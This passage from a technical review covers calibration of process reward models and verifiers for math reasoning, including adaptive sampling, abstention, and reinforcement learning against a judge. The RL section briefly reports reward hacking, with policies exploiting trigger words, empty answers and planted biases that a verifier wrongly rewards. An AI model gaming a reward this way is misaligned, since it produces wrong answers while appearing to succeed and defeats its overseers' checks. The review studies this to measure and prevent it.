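The proof's correction from held-out data is a form of conformal prediction. For example, given 99 held-out questions with measured success rates, the method calculates how far each prediction exceeded the measured rate, sorts these differences from lowest to highest, and subtracts the 90th from every new prediction. If a new question is exchangeable with the 99, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely, its difference is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of ranking among the lowest 90, in which case the adjusted prediction is no higher than the measured rate.

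The theorem leaves the predictions unchanged and replaces β with β̃, which depends on the held-out data and is at least as large as β. A guarantee of 0.89 is therefore the best case. If the PRM's 10th percentile were too high for a quarter of the questions, the guarantee would be 0.99 × 0.75 ≈ 0.74.

The theorem also assumes unlimited samples and a perfect selector. The experiments stop at 64 samples, which give a 99% chance of including a correct solution only if each attempt succeeds at least 7% of the time. That is about the average success rate on AIME, so 64 samples are too few for many of its questions. The verifier must then pick a correct solution from the samples. Even on MATH500, Llama-3.2-1B reached only 48% accuracy with best-of-64 selection.

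Held-out MATH questions provide no guarantee for AIME, however many there are, because AIME questions are not exchangeable with them. A PRM calibrated on MATH is likely to overestimate more on an AIME question than on a typical held-out MATH question, so the AIME question's difference would tend to rank near the top.

Thirty AIME questions from one year would be enough to apply the adjustment to the next year's exams, if the exams were comparable. But if more than a tenth of the questions are impossible for the generator, a valid prediction has to be 0 for some of them. A prediction of 0 calls for unlimited sampling, so the guarantee would hold but have little practical use.

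### Can unlabelled data replace new labels?

Unlabelled problems and answers are easy to collect, but they can't repair calibration without an assumption about what has stayed the same. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this with a simple case. Suppose all the new answers look identical to the verifier, and either 25% or 75% of them are correct. The unlabelled data are the same in both situations, so any method must give the same score in both, and that score will be at least 0.25 off in one of them.

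Importance weighting assumes covariate shift. It gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new problems, using the ratio

$$w(x) = \frac{\text{frequency of } x \text{ among the new problems}}{\text{frequency of } x \text{ in the calibration set}}.$$

If each case's chance of success hasn't changed, the weighted calibration error equals the error on the new problems, so minimising one minimises the other. However, the calibration set has to contain every kind of new problem, because weighting can't make up for missing examples.

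Afrin and Shihab tested this on language models that judge an answer by writing the probability that it is correct. They covered eight domains, including grade-school maths, code and reading comprehension, with 40 answers in each. For every ordered pair of domains, they fitted corrections on 24 answers from the first domain and tested them on 24 from the second. The corrections could also use the other 16 answers from the second domain, with or without their labels. Eight judges and 56 pairs gave 448 tests.

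The table shows the average Brier score against right-or-wrong outcomes, calculated from the reported changes. "Made worse" is the share of tests with a higher Brier score than that of the raw scores.

| Correction | Data from the new domain | Brier | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.41 | – |
| Platt scaling | none | 0.36 | 34% |
| Platt scaling with importance weighting | 16 unlabelled answers | 0.36 | 34% |
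| Platt scaling with estimated base-rate correction | 16 unlabelled answers | 0.44 | 49% |
| Temperature scaling | none | 0.27 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling on the seven other domains | none | 0.25 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling on the new domain | 16 labelled answers | 0.24 | 9% |

Importance weighting made no difference because the calibration set contained hardly anything that resembled the new domain, at least as measured from the words in each question. A simple classifier could use those words to tell the domains apart almost perfectly. After the researchers limited extreme weights, the rest were nearly equal. The method worked in an artificial test where the data did overlap, lowering the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256.

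MATH and AIME overlap more, because MATH contains some past AIME questions. But these are rare, so they would need very large weights, and the fit would then depend on a handful of examples. Large weights also loosen risk guarantees. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses (2026)* uses importance weighting to extend these guarantees to shifted data, but the allowance for sampling error grows in proportion to the weights.

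The base-rate correction in the table estimates the new share of correct answers without labels. It starts with the old share, corrects the scores, takes their average as the new share, and repeats until the share stops changing. Afrin and Shihab found that this helped when they simulated pure label shift, but on real changes of domain it was the only method that made the average Brier score worse than leaving the scores unchanged. Both the estimate and the correction assume that only the share of correct answers has changed, so if wrong answers look more convincing in the new domain, the method can overestimate that share.

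Temperature scaling with sixteen labels did better than any of the unlabelled methods, but its Brier score of 0.24 was close to the 0.25 that scoring every answer 0.5 would give. These judges were poor at telling right answers from wrong, with an average AUROC of 0.61, so temperature scaling may have helped mostly by moving overconfident scores towards 0.5.

Results from stronger judges are better evidence that labels from the new domain repair calibration. For four models with seven to nine billion parameters, fitting Platt scaling on another domain raised the average Brier score (lower is better) from 0.30 to 0.32, while fitting it on 16 labels from the new domain lowered the score to 0.18. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier model tested, started at 0.23. Fitting on another domain raised its score to 0.28, while fitting on 16 labels from the new domain lowered it to 0.18.

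#### Detecting the shift

Detecting miscalibration is a more modest goal than repairing it, since a detector only has to signal when the user should collect labels. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models (2025)* advises developers to track the distribution of scores and the disagreement between verifiers. These checks are easy to run, but they can miss a complete failure of calibration. In an example by Afrin and Shihab, half the answers score 0.25 and half score 0.75, and each score matches its success rate. In a second domain, the success rates are reversed, so answers that score 0.25 are right 75% of the time and answers that score 0.75 are right 25% of the time. Both domains have the same distribution of scores and the same overall accuracy, but the calibration error is 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

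The change in overall accuracy was also a weak warning sign in their experiments. Its correlation with the harm or benefit from a transferred Platt fit was 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55), and only 0.09 with answers from another generator. They also built a statistical test that rejects a calibration only when the labels show that its error exceeds a chosen limit. In simulations with a limit of 0.10, the test caught none of the failures with 256 labels per domain and 13% with 1,024. Using those labels to refit the calibration would be much more useful.

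### Models that predict their own correctness

A language model can also estimate whether its own answer is correct, without a separate verifier. Kadavath and colleagues studied this in 2022 in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. In recent work, the model writes a probability after its answer, or researchers compute one from the probabilities of the words it generates. Two studies from 2026 measured this kind of confidence on both MATH500 and AIME for Qwen3-8B, which solves far more AIME problems than most of the generators in the PRM experiments.

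The table shows the ECE. The first four rows come from *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), and the rest come from *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026).

| Study | Training and source of confidence | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | No extra training, written | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
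| | CalibSFT, written | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| | RLCR, written | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| | CalibSFT, then RLCR, written | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Ma, Wen and colleagues | No extra training, written | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| | Reinforcement learning on correctness, word probabilities | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| | The same model, separate confidence classifier | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| | DCPO, written | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

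Models that judge their own work show the same pattern as the PRMs. Without calibration training, their ECE is at least three times as high on AIME as on MATH500 in both studies. Adding a classifier after training barely improved calibration on AIME 2024 and worsened it on MATH500.

Even after calibration training, a model's confidence can also fall too little on harder problems. RLCR rewards a model for correct answers and penalises the squared error of its written confidence. After this training, Qwen3-8B's success rate was 39 percentage points lower on MinervaMath, a harder benchmark, than on MATH500, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

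CalibSFT comes closest to repairing calibration on AIME. Wang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each training question and fine-tuned the model to write a confidence equal to the average of the question's success rate and the answer's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). After this training, the model solves 47% of AIME 2024 and its confidence has an ECE of 0.08, whereas always predicting 0 would give an ECE of 0.47. Its confidence also separates right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.89.

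The same model became badly underconfident on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. It solved 95% of them both before and after CalibSFT, but its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.31. A likely explanation is that the training targets averaged about 0.5, because Wang and colleagues used equally many examples for each confidence value. That average is close to the success rate on AIME but far below the rate on GSM8K. RLCR training afterwards brought the ECE on GSM8K back to 0.03 and kept most of the improvement on AIME.

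These results show that a model can be fairly well calibrated on AIME if its training covers suitable problems. Both studies trained on DeepScaleR, a large collection of mathematics problems, and Wang and colleagues count AIME as in-distribution, so the results don't show that calibration on easy problems transfers to hard ones.

Ma, Wen and colleagues also found that the choice of label can matter more on AIME than on MATH500. DCPO trains the written confidence separately from the answer, with a target that combines the question's success rate with whether that particular answer was correct. Training on the success rate alone gave an ECE of 0.04 on MATH500, 0.33 on AIME 2024 and 0.43 on AIME 2025. Training on the particular answer's correctness alone gave 0.07, 0.17 and 0.14. Averaging over a question's answers makes the labels less noisy, but here it gave much worse calibration on the harder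 problems.

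## What does a calibrated verifier buy when answers are sampled?

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so calibration alone doesn't help pick the best of several answers to one question. Calibration matters when a system compares a score with a fixed threshold, for instance to decide how many answers to sample or whether to answer at all. *Score × Decoder* (2026) explains that declining to answer requires scores that are comparable across questions, not just correctly ordered within each one.

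### How many samples does a question need?

Park and colleagues use the calibrated score to set the number of samples for each question, a method they call instance-adaptive scaling, or IAS. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then *N* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>N</sup>. For at least one correct answer with probability *C*, this must be no more than 1 − *C*. Taking logarithms gives

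$$N = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)},$$

rounded up to a whole number. The table uses *C* = 0.99 and a cap of 64 samples, as in their experiments.

| Success probability | Samples needed | Samples allowed | Chance of at least one correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 2 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 7 | 7 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 44 | 44 | 99% |
| 0.07 | 64 | 64 | 99% |
| 0.05 | 90 | 64 | 96% |
| 0.01 | 459 | 64 | 47% |

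The cap takes effect at scores just below 0.07. If the verifier scores a question at 0.9 when its success probability is 0.1, the question gets two samples, with a 19% chance that at least one is correct. The opposite mistake, scoring 0.1 when the probability is 0.9, only wastes 42 samples, so Park and colleagues use the cautious 10th percentile in the formula.

The target *C* controls the total number of samples. Lowering it from 0.99 to 0.9 halves the number drawn for every question below the cap, apart from rounding, because log 0.1 is half of log 0.01.

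### Results with up to 64 samples

The raw scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B allow only about one sample per MATH500 question, so accuracy is the same as for a single attempt. The table compares these results with those from the fine-tuned PRM's scores. In both cases, the original PRM picks the final answer.

| Generator | Raw rule | Calibrated rule | All 64 samples | Share of samples used by calibrated rule |
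|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.8% | 46.2% | 47.6% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.7% | 62.2% | 64.4% | 36% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 80.4% | 82.4% | 34% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 75.4% | 76.6% | 25% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.7% | 85.7% | 86.4% | 31% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 83.7% | 85.4% | 23% |

The calibrated rule scores 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points lower than always taking 64 samples, but for five of the six generators it uses at most slightly more than a third as many samples. It takes about four times as many samples on the hardest MATH500 questions as on the easiest.

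These figures don't show how much of the reduction in samples comes from adapting the number to each question. The calibrated rule takes 20 samples per question on average for R1-Qwen-7B, and taking 20 for every question might do about as well. Park and colleagues plot the accuracy of several fixed sample counts by difficulty level, but they don't report a fixed count that matches the rule's average.

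The calibration set also has to be labelled, which by the earlier estimate means generating about as much text as 300,000 complete solutions for a single generator. The rule saves 44 samples per question for R1-Qwen-7B, so it would have to handle about 6,800 questions to make up for the labelling. This makes it worthwhile for a system that answers many similar questions with the same generator.

On AIME, the calibrated rule uses 91% to 100% of the 64 samples, so it saves little. This is partly appropriate, since the generators rarely solve these questions. Park and colleagues mention that a system could instead return "I don't know" or pass such questions to a stronger model, but they didn't test either option.

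The AIME accuracy figures are too noisy to compare. R1-Qwen-7B drops from 26.7% with all 64 samples to 18.0% with the calibrated rule, while Qwen-2.5-7B rises from 11.7% to 18.9%. Llama-3.2-1B solves one question with the calibrated rule and none with ordinary best-of-64, but the rule uses all 64 samples on every question, so something other than the number of samples must account for the difference.

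### Raw scores can do as well

The results for calibration are less favourable with another PRM, Math-Shepherd. Its raw scores for bare questions are lower than the Qwen PRM's, so the uncalibrated rule already takes 5.5 samples per question on MATH500 and 7.7 on AIME. The table shows accuracy, with the average number of samples in brackets.

| Generator and benchmark | Raw rule | Calibrated rule | All 64 samples |
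|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH500 | 84.4% (5.5) | 83.5% (6.7) | 84.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 54.2% (5.5) | 54.5% (15.9) | 56.2% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 81.4% (5.5) | 82.1% (15.9) | 84.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, AIME | 15.0% (7.7) | 15.1% (36.7) | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME | 4.4% (7.7) | 3.6% (46.8) | 3.3% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, AIME | 22.6% (7.7) | 27.6% (54.1) | 30.0% |

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the raw rule is slightly more accurate than the calibrated one on MATH500 and uses fewer samples. On AIME, it is about as accurate with a fifth of the samples. For R1-Qwen-7B, the calibrated rule is 5 points more accurate on AIME but uses seven times as many samples.

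The raw rule does well here because the first few samples bring most of the benefit. If each attempt succeeds half the time, a second sample raises the chance of having a correct answer from 50% to 75%, while an eighth raises it from 99.2% to 99.6%. A badly calibrated verifier whose scores happen to lead to about five samples therefore gets most of the available accuracy. The Qwen PRM's raw scores are a much easier baseline to beat, because they rarely lead to a second sample.

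Extra samples can lower accuracy if the verifier selects badly. R1-Qwen-7B solves 14.1% of AIME questions in a single attempt. When ReasonEval chooses the answer, accuracy falls to 8.1% under the raw rule (about 10 samples), 4.7% under the calibrated rule (about 53) and 0% with all 64. The calibrated rule correctly allocates many attempts to these questions, but ReasonEval then picks wrong answers from the larger pool.

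Park and colleagues state that they aim to adjust the number of samples to each question's predicted chance of success, not to outperform every other way of using extra samples. The Math-Shepherd results don't refute their method by that standard, but someone who only wants more accuracy for less compute should try a small fixed number of samples first.

### Averaging over the predicted distribution

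Putting a single number into the IAS formula ignores how uncertain the verifier is about it. Ma and colleagues instead use the whole distribution that their transport map predicts. They take *M* percentiles of the success probability, *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>M</sub>, and choose the smallest *N* for which

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl[1-(1-p_m)^N\bigr] \ge C.$$

The left side is the predicted chance that at least one of *N* samples is correct, averaged over the possible success probabilities.

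Suppose a question is equally likely to have a success probability of 0.9 or 0.1. The mean is 0.5, for which the ordinary formula gives 7 samples at *C* = 0.99. Seven samples are almost certain to include a correct answer if the question is easy, but have only a 52% chance if it is hard. The average chance is 76%, well short of the target. Ma and colleagues' rule requires

$$0.5 \times 0.1^N + 0.5 \times 0.9^N \le 0.01,$$

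which takes 38 samples. The averaged rule never asks for fewer samples than the mean would, because (1 − *p*)<sup>N</sup> is a convex function of *p*: the extra failures on hard questions outweigh the failures avoided on easy ones.

The 10th percentile in this example is 0.1, which gives 44 samples, so Park and colleagues' rule is slightly more cautious here than the averaged rule. It can also be less cautious. If 5% of similar questions have a success probability of 0.1 and the rest have 0.9, the 10th percentile is 0.9 and their rule gives 2 samples. The averaged rule gives 16 because the average includes the hard 5%.

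This sensitivity can require many extra samples. If the predicted distribution puts 2% of its weight on a success probability of 0, no number of samples reaches a 99% chance of at least one success, so the rule always draws the maximum number allowed. The result then depends on the lowest part of the distribution, where labels from eight rollouts are least informative.

Ma and colleagues varied *C* from 0.5 to 0.999 with a cap of 64 samples. With the Qwen PRM's raw scores, the number of samples and the accuracy hardly changed. With the transport map, both rose, and R1-Qwen-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B came close to their best MATH500 accuracy with about six samples, a tenth of the maximum. But accuracy would also rise if every question received the same increase in samples, so the curves don't show that the rule gives extra samples to the right questions. Ma and colleagues also used the ordinary formula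 for the raw scores and the averaged one for the transport map, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

Qiao and colleagues tested the ordinary rule on image-based problems with a cap of 16 samples. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks. InternVL3-8B averages 51.8% with a single attempt.

| Verifier | All 16 samples | IAS |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PRM | 55.0% | 54.9% |
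| Quantile fine-tuning | 56.0% | 55.5% |
| BayesianPRM with labels from the generator | 56.8% | 56.1% |

The better-calibrated verifiers are more accurate under IAS, but they are already more accurate when every question gets 16 samples, and that lead must come from better ranking. Qiao and colleagues don't report how many samples IAS used with each verifier, so we can't tell from their results whether calibration saved any compute.

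### Adaptive beam search

Beam search uses the verifier while the generator is still writing. In Park and colleagues' setup, each round starts from 8 unfinished solutions, and the generator writes 8 continuations of each. The verifier scores all 64, and the 8 with the highest scores start the next round.

They reduced this effort in two ways. The first gives each unfinished solution fewer continuations. If the lowest 10th percentile among the eight solutions is 0.2, the IAS formula gives 21 samples, so three continuations per solution are enough, for a total of 24 instead of 64. The second keeps fewer unfinished solutions. If the best one has a 10th percentile of 0.5, the formula gives 7 samples. That solution already gets 8 continuations, so the search can drop the others.

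The table shows accuracy with the calibrated Qwen PRM. The brackets give the number of generations as a share of those in full beam search.

| Generator and benchmark | Single attempt | Full beam search | Fewer solutions kept | Fewer continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH500 | 22.6% | 53.6% | 51.8% (90%) | 53.2% (99%) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH500 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 85.4% (53%) | 85.6% (58%) |
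| R1-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 75.6% | 82.8% | 84.6% (33%) | 87.4% (37%) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, AIME | 8.9% | 21.7% | 15.0% (65%) | 18.3% (74%) |
| R1-Qwen-7B, AIME | 14.1% | 13.3% | 20.0% (36%) | 31.7% (45%) |

The most striking result is for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, where it solved 19 questions instead of 8 with less than half the generations. These counts are small, and because of the computation required, Park and colleagues ran each beam search experiment only once and applied the search every five steps instead of every step.

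Full beam search is also a weak baseline for R1-Qwen-7B, since on AIME it does no better than a single attempt. The gap between full and adaptive search is even larger with ReasonEval. On the first 100 MATH500 problems, R1-Qwen-7B solves 48% with full beam search and 89% with either adaptive version, using about a third of the compute. This is probably because a smaller search gives a poor verifier fewer chances to score a bad continuation above a good one. If so, a fixed search of the same reduced size might improve accuracy just as much. Park and colleagues didn't run adaptive beam search with raw scores, so their experiments can't separate the effect of calibration from that of searching less.

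### Stopping early

The IAS rule for best-of-N sets the number of samples before the generator writes anything. Li and colleagues instead have the generator write solutions in batches, and they check after each batch whether to stop. BetaPRM gives every solution a score and an uncertainty, which together form a range. Sampling stops when the bottom of the best solution's range is above the top of every other range. Otherwise, the generator rewrites part of a competing solution, starting from a weak or uncertain step.

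On four image-based benchmarks, this used 17% to 34% fewer tokens (the units of text a language model writes) than always taking 16 samples, and it raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.0 points. When Li and colleagues replaced BetaPRM with a standard PRM and estimated the uncertainty from its score alone, accuracy was 0.7 to 3.6 points lower and the token count was usually higher. BetaPRM's better ranking probably explains part of that gap.

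This stopping rule doesn't need calibrated scores. If every score were 0.2 too high and the uncertainties stayed the same, all the ranges would shift together and the decision wouldn't change. That may be why the method works even though Qiao and colleagues found BetaPRM slightly worse calibrated than a standard PRM. The rule does need reasonable uncertainty estimates, and it can waste samples on easy questions, because sampling continues when two correct solutions score almost the same and their ranges overlap.

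Stopping at a fixed score depends on calibration only near that score. *RubricRefine* (2026) tests a system in which a language model revises its plan for using software tools until a verifier gives the plan the maximum score of 10. With GPT-4.1-mini as the verifier, the ECE was 0.106 without correction, and plans with the maximum score succeeded about as often as the score implied. Gemma-4-26B had a higher ECE of 0.165, and 87% of the plans it scored 10 succeeded. A user who accepts a 13% failure rate could stop at that score, however large the calibration errors are at lower scores.

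The same verifier was less reliable on fresh, unrevised plans, where its AUROC fell from 0.795 to 0.700. A calibration check for a stopping rule therefore has to use the kind of answers the procedure produces.

### Declining to answer

A calibrated score also lets developers choose an error rate in advance. If a system answers only when the score is at least 0.8, at least 80% of its answers should be correct. This requires the score to be calibrated for the questions the system actually receives.

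*Certified by Abstention* (2026) uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, to set a threshold for accepting a model's answers, then tests that threshold on the same model's answers to other benchmarks. For Qwen3.5-4B, the limit on the error rate among accepted answers was 16%. The table shows the results for a probe, a small classifier trained on GSM8K to recognise correct answers.

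| New benchmark | Error rate, all answers | Share accepted | Error rate, accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C | 7% | 60% | 6% |
| BBH-logic | 19% | 60% | 17% |
| CSQA | 20% | 52% | 15% |
| StrategyQA | 33% | 59% | 29% |

On ARC-C, the error rate stays within the limit, but it would have even if no answers were rejected. On StrategyQA, the threshold rejects 41% of the answers, and the error rate among the rest is still almost twice the limit. Using the model's own confidence instead accepts only 9% of the StrategyQA answers, yet 27% of those are wrong.

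## Does calibration last when a model is trained against the verifier?

Unlike using a verifier's scores to decide how many answers to sample, reinforcement learning changes the generator, training it to produce high-scoring answers more often. Reinforcement learning is a harder test of calibration than a new set of problems, because it moves the generator towards any answers the verifier overestimates.

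A low ECE before training is little assurance that a verifier will stay calibrated. Suppose 1% of a policy's answers contain a phrase that raises the verifier's score by 0.9, and all of those answers are wrong. They add at most 0.009 to the ECE. If training spreads the phrase to half of all answers, they can add 0.45. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested errors of this kind on arithmetic problems. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that when the verifier wrongly rewarded answers for containing "python", the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate verifier. A trigger that earned the false reward only half the time did no such damage, because the policy didn't learn to use it.

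Calibration can also fail just because the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak generators but only 17% from strong ones, even though none of the generators had been trained against it.

### How scoring errors enter the update

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The policy writes several answers to the same question, and training compares their rewards. If *G* answers get rewards *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r*<sub>G</sub>, the advantage of answer *i* is

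$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\mathrm{sd}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where *r̄* is the group's average reward. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one, in proportion to its size. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

The table shows what different scoring errors do to an invented group of four answers, of which the first two are correct.

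| Scores | Advantages, Dr. GRPO | Advantages, GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 | +0.4, +0.2, −0.2, −0.4 | +1.26, +0.63, −0.63, −1.26 |
| All 0.1 higher | +0.4, +0.2, −0.2, −0.4 | +1.26, +0.63, −0.63, −1.26 |
| Compressed: 0.6, 0.55, 0.45, 0.4 | +0.1, +0.05, −0.05, −0.1 | +1.26, +0.63, −0.63, −1.26 |
| Last answer overestimated: 0.9, 0.7, 0.3, 0.9 | +0.2, 0, −0.4, +0.2 | +0.82, 0, −1.63, +0.82 |

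An overestimate cancels if it is the same for every answer to a question. A verifier could score every answer to a hard question 0.5 too high and every answer to an easy one correctly, and the update would be the same as with accurate scores. Much of the miscalibration in the AIME experiments was of this kind, because it came from the question's difficulty. But an overestimate of one particular wrong answer doesn't cancel, and in the last row, training reinforces that answer as strongly as the best correct one.

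Compressed scores weaken the update under Dr. GRPO. If *k* of the *G* answers are correct, and the correct and wrong ones have average scores *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>0</sub>, the average advantage of a correct answer is

$$\left(1-\frac{k}{G}\right)(m_1-m_0).$$

An answer key scores correct answers 1 and wrong ones 0, so its gap *m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>0</sub> is 1. A verifier with a gap of 0.3 pushes the model toward correct answers 30% as strongly, on average, as the answer key does. Gupta and Joshi give the equivalent result for verifiers that only accept or reject, where the gap is 1 minus the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates.

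*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a related limit on training speed. The time needed to improve the policy by a given amount is at least proportional to *V*<sup>−1/3</sup>, where *V* is the variance of rewards across answers to the same question, averaged over questions. This holds even if the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly. Shrinking all score differences to a quarter of their size divides *V* by 16, which raises this minimum time by a factor of about 2.5.

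Dividing by the standard deviation restores compressed scores to full size, but it also amplifies noise. If eight wrong answers score between 0.02 and 0.04, the differences among them probably mean nothing, yet after division they count as much as the differences in a group of four right and four wrong answers. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that omitting the division improved results when rewards were noisy and continuous, and made little difference for right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics.

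### A frozen judge over 100 training steps

Agnihotri and Kapoor measured calibration throughout training. Their policy was Qwen3-1.7B, and their judge was FxAI-DM, which had no access to the answer key. The judge's Platt correction was fitted on other models' MATH answers and did not change during training.

Each of the 100 steps used 32 problems from levels 3 to 5 of the MATH training set, with eight answers to each. The researchers checked all 25,600 answers against the answer key but didn't use the results in training. For comparison, they ran the same training with a standard judge, the base model Qwen3.8-27B. They gave it the same question and calibrated it in the same way. The table shows how well each judge scored the answers of the policy it was training.

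| Judge | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Average score minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FxAI-DM | 0.074 | 0.077 | 0.956 | −0.04 to −0.06 |
| Standard judge | 0.141 | 0.106 | 0.943 | −0.09 to −0.13 |

FxAI-DM's scores were slightly too low, and the average error hardly changed over the 100 steps. A likely cause is label shift, since only 36% of the calibration answers were correct, while the untrained policy answered correctly in at least half of its eight attempts on 69% of the training problems. GRPO removes most of this kind of error because the error affects all answers to a question similarly.

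The next table shows the accuracy of the trained policies, measured with answer keys.

| Reward used in training | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | 11.3% | 9.4% |
| Random | 72.8% | 12.3% | 8.5% |
| Standard judge | 75.5% | 12.9% | 10.0% |
| FxAI-DM | 76.8% | 16.5% | 10.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 14.4% | 13.1% |

On MATH500, FxAI-DM did as well as the answer key (the 95% interval for the difference is −1.8 to +1.5 points). The random reward is an important control because Qwen models sometimes improve no matter what reward they are given. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. In this experiment, random rewards added less than one point, so the judge's scores must have caused most of the gain.

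The better judge's advantage over the standard judge is 1.3 points, with an interval from −0.5 to +3.1, so it could be due to chance. Halfway through training, the standard judge was ahead by about a point. The better judge gained so little partly because 57% of the groups had eight correct or eight wrong answers, so they had no correct answers to rank above wrong ones.

Even a clear advantage wouldn't have shown that calibration was responsible, because FxAI-DM also ranks answers better. In groups with a single correct answer, it gave that answer the highest score 59% of the time, against 52% for the standard judge. There was no comparison with FxAI-DM's raw scores. The Platt correction is almost a pure shift in log-odds, so under GRPO the raw scores might have trained nearly the same policy.

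The policy also didn't change much in 100 steps. Its accuracy rose by less than five points, its answers grew from about 840 to 1,060 tokens, and the training objective included a small penalty for drifting from the original model. Exploitation often takes longer to appear. In studies that Gupta and Joshi review, policies converged within about 170 steps on empty answers that a judge accepted, discovered planted biases after 68 to 478 steps, and began to exploit a fine-tuned judge near step 450. Step sizes differ between these studies, but a stable average over 100 steps is weak evidence of stability over 1,000.

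Agnihotri and Kapoor ran each reward with one random seed, on one small policy, and only on mathematics. The judge is about 15 times the size of the policy, so the results may not carry over to a policy as capable as its judge. These results, too, need confirmation from outside the company that built FxAI-DM.

### Training on problems the policy mostly fails

A judge could add most to an answer key on hard problems. When all eight of the policy's answers to a problem are wrong, the key gives each of them 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore selected the 1,758 training problems that the untrained policy solved in at most three of eight attempts, and trained new policies on them for 50 steps.

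They added partial credit to the reward. FxAI-DM estimated which step contained the first error, and an answer's progress was the expected share of its steps before that error. With *r* as the calibrated probability that the final answer is correct, the reward was

$$r + (1-r)\times 0.5 \times \text{progress}.$$

The estimated error locations were informative. The policy reached the right answer 13% of the time when it restarted failed solutions just before the step that FxAI-DM picked, but only 7% of the time when that step was included. Including a randomly chosen step made no difference.

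The table shows the results, including those for a hybrid reward that equals 1 when the answer matches the answer key and half the answer's progress score when it doesn't.

| Reward used in training | MATH500 | MATH500, level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | 44.8% |
| FxAI-DM alone | 74.1% | 48.9% |
| Answer key | 75.3% | 50.6% |
| Answer key with partial credit | 75.7% | 52.1% |

FxAI-DM alone improved the policy by 1.9 points on MATH500 (95% interval 0.2 to 3.8). Its gain was 1.2 points smaller than the answer key's, but the difference isn't significant (−2.9 to +0.5). Accuracy on the training problems over the last ten steps was also lower, at 19.6% compared with 23.0% for the answer key. The hybrid's small lead over the answer key could also be chance.

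In this run, FxAI-DM's probabilities averaged 0.28 although only 17% of the answers were correct, but it still ranked the answers well. Correct answers received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a gap of 0.32, compared with a gap of 1 when the answer key sets the reward.

Agnihotri and Kapoor blame overconfidence for the weaker result, but this is doubtful because GRPO compares answers to the same question, so a score that is too high by the same amount for all of them cancels out. The update depends on the gap between the rewards for correct and wrong answers, and partial credit caused part of the narrowing in that gap. The rewards of 0.73 for correct answers and 0.41 for wrong ones must include partial credit, because rewards average 0.46 over all answers while the probabilities average only 0.28. In a separate check, failed attempts had an average progress of 0.51, which implies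 average probabilities of about 0.62 for correct answers and 0.21 for wrong ones. The gap was therefore about 0.41 before partial credit and 0.32 after it.

The proposed refit on hard answers would make the probabilities more accurate, but it could weaken the training signal. For example, the base-rate correction for these problems would lower probabilities of 0.62 and 0.21 to 0.37 and 0.09. This would shrink the gap between them from 0.41 to 0.28, and Dr. GRPO wouldn't scale it back up. FxAI-DM already gave 35% of correct answers a probability below 0.5, and lowering all the scores would increase that share.

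A simpler explanation for some of the shortfall is that the policy trained by FxAI-DM alone was slower to start improving. After 25 steps it was no better than the untrained model, and its training accuracy was still rising when the run stopped at step 50. More steps or a higher learning rate might close a small gap. The share of wrong answers that FxAI-DM judged correct stayed at 9% to 10%, so there was no sign that the policy was exploiting the verifier.

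### Two software verifiers that select equally well

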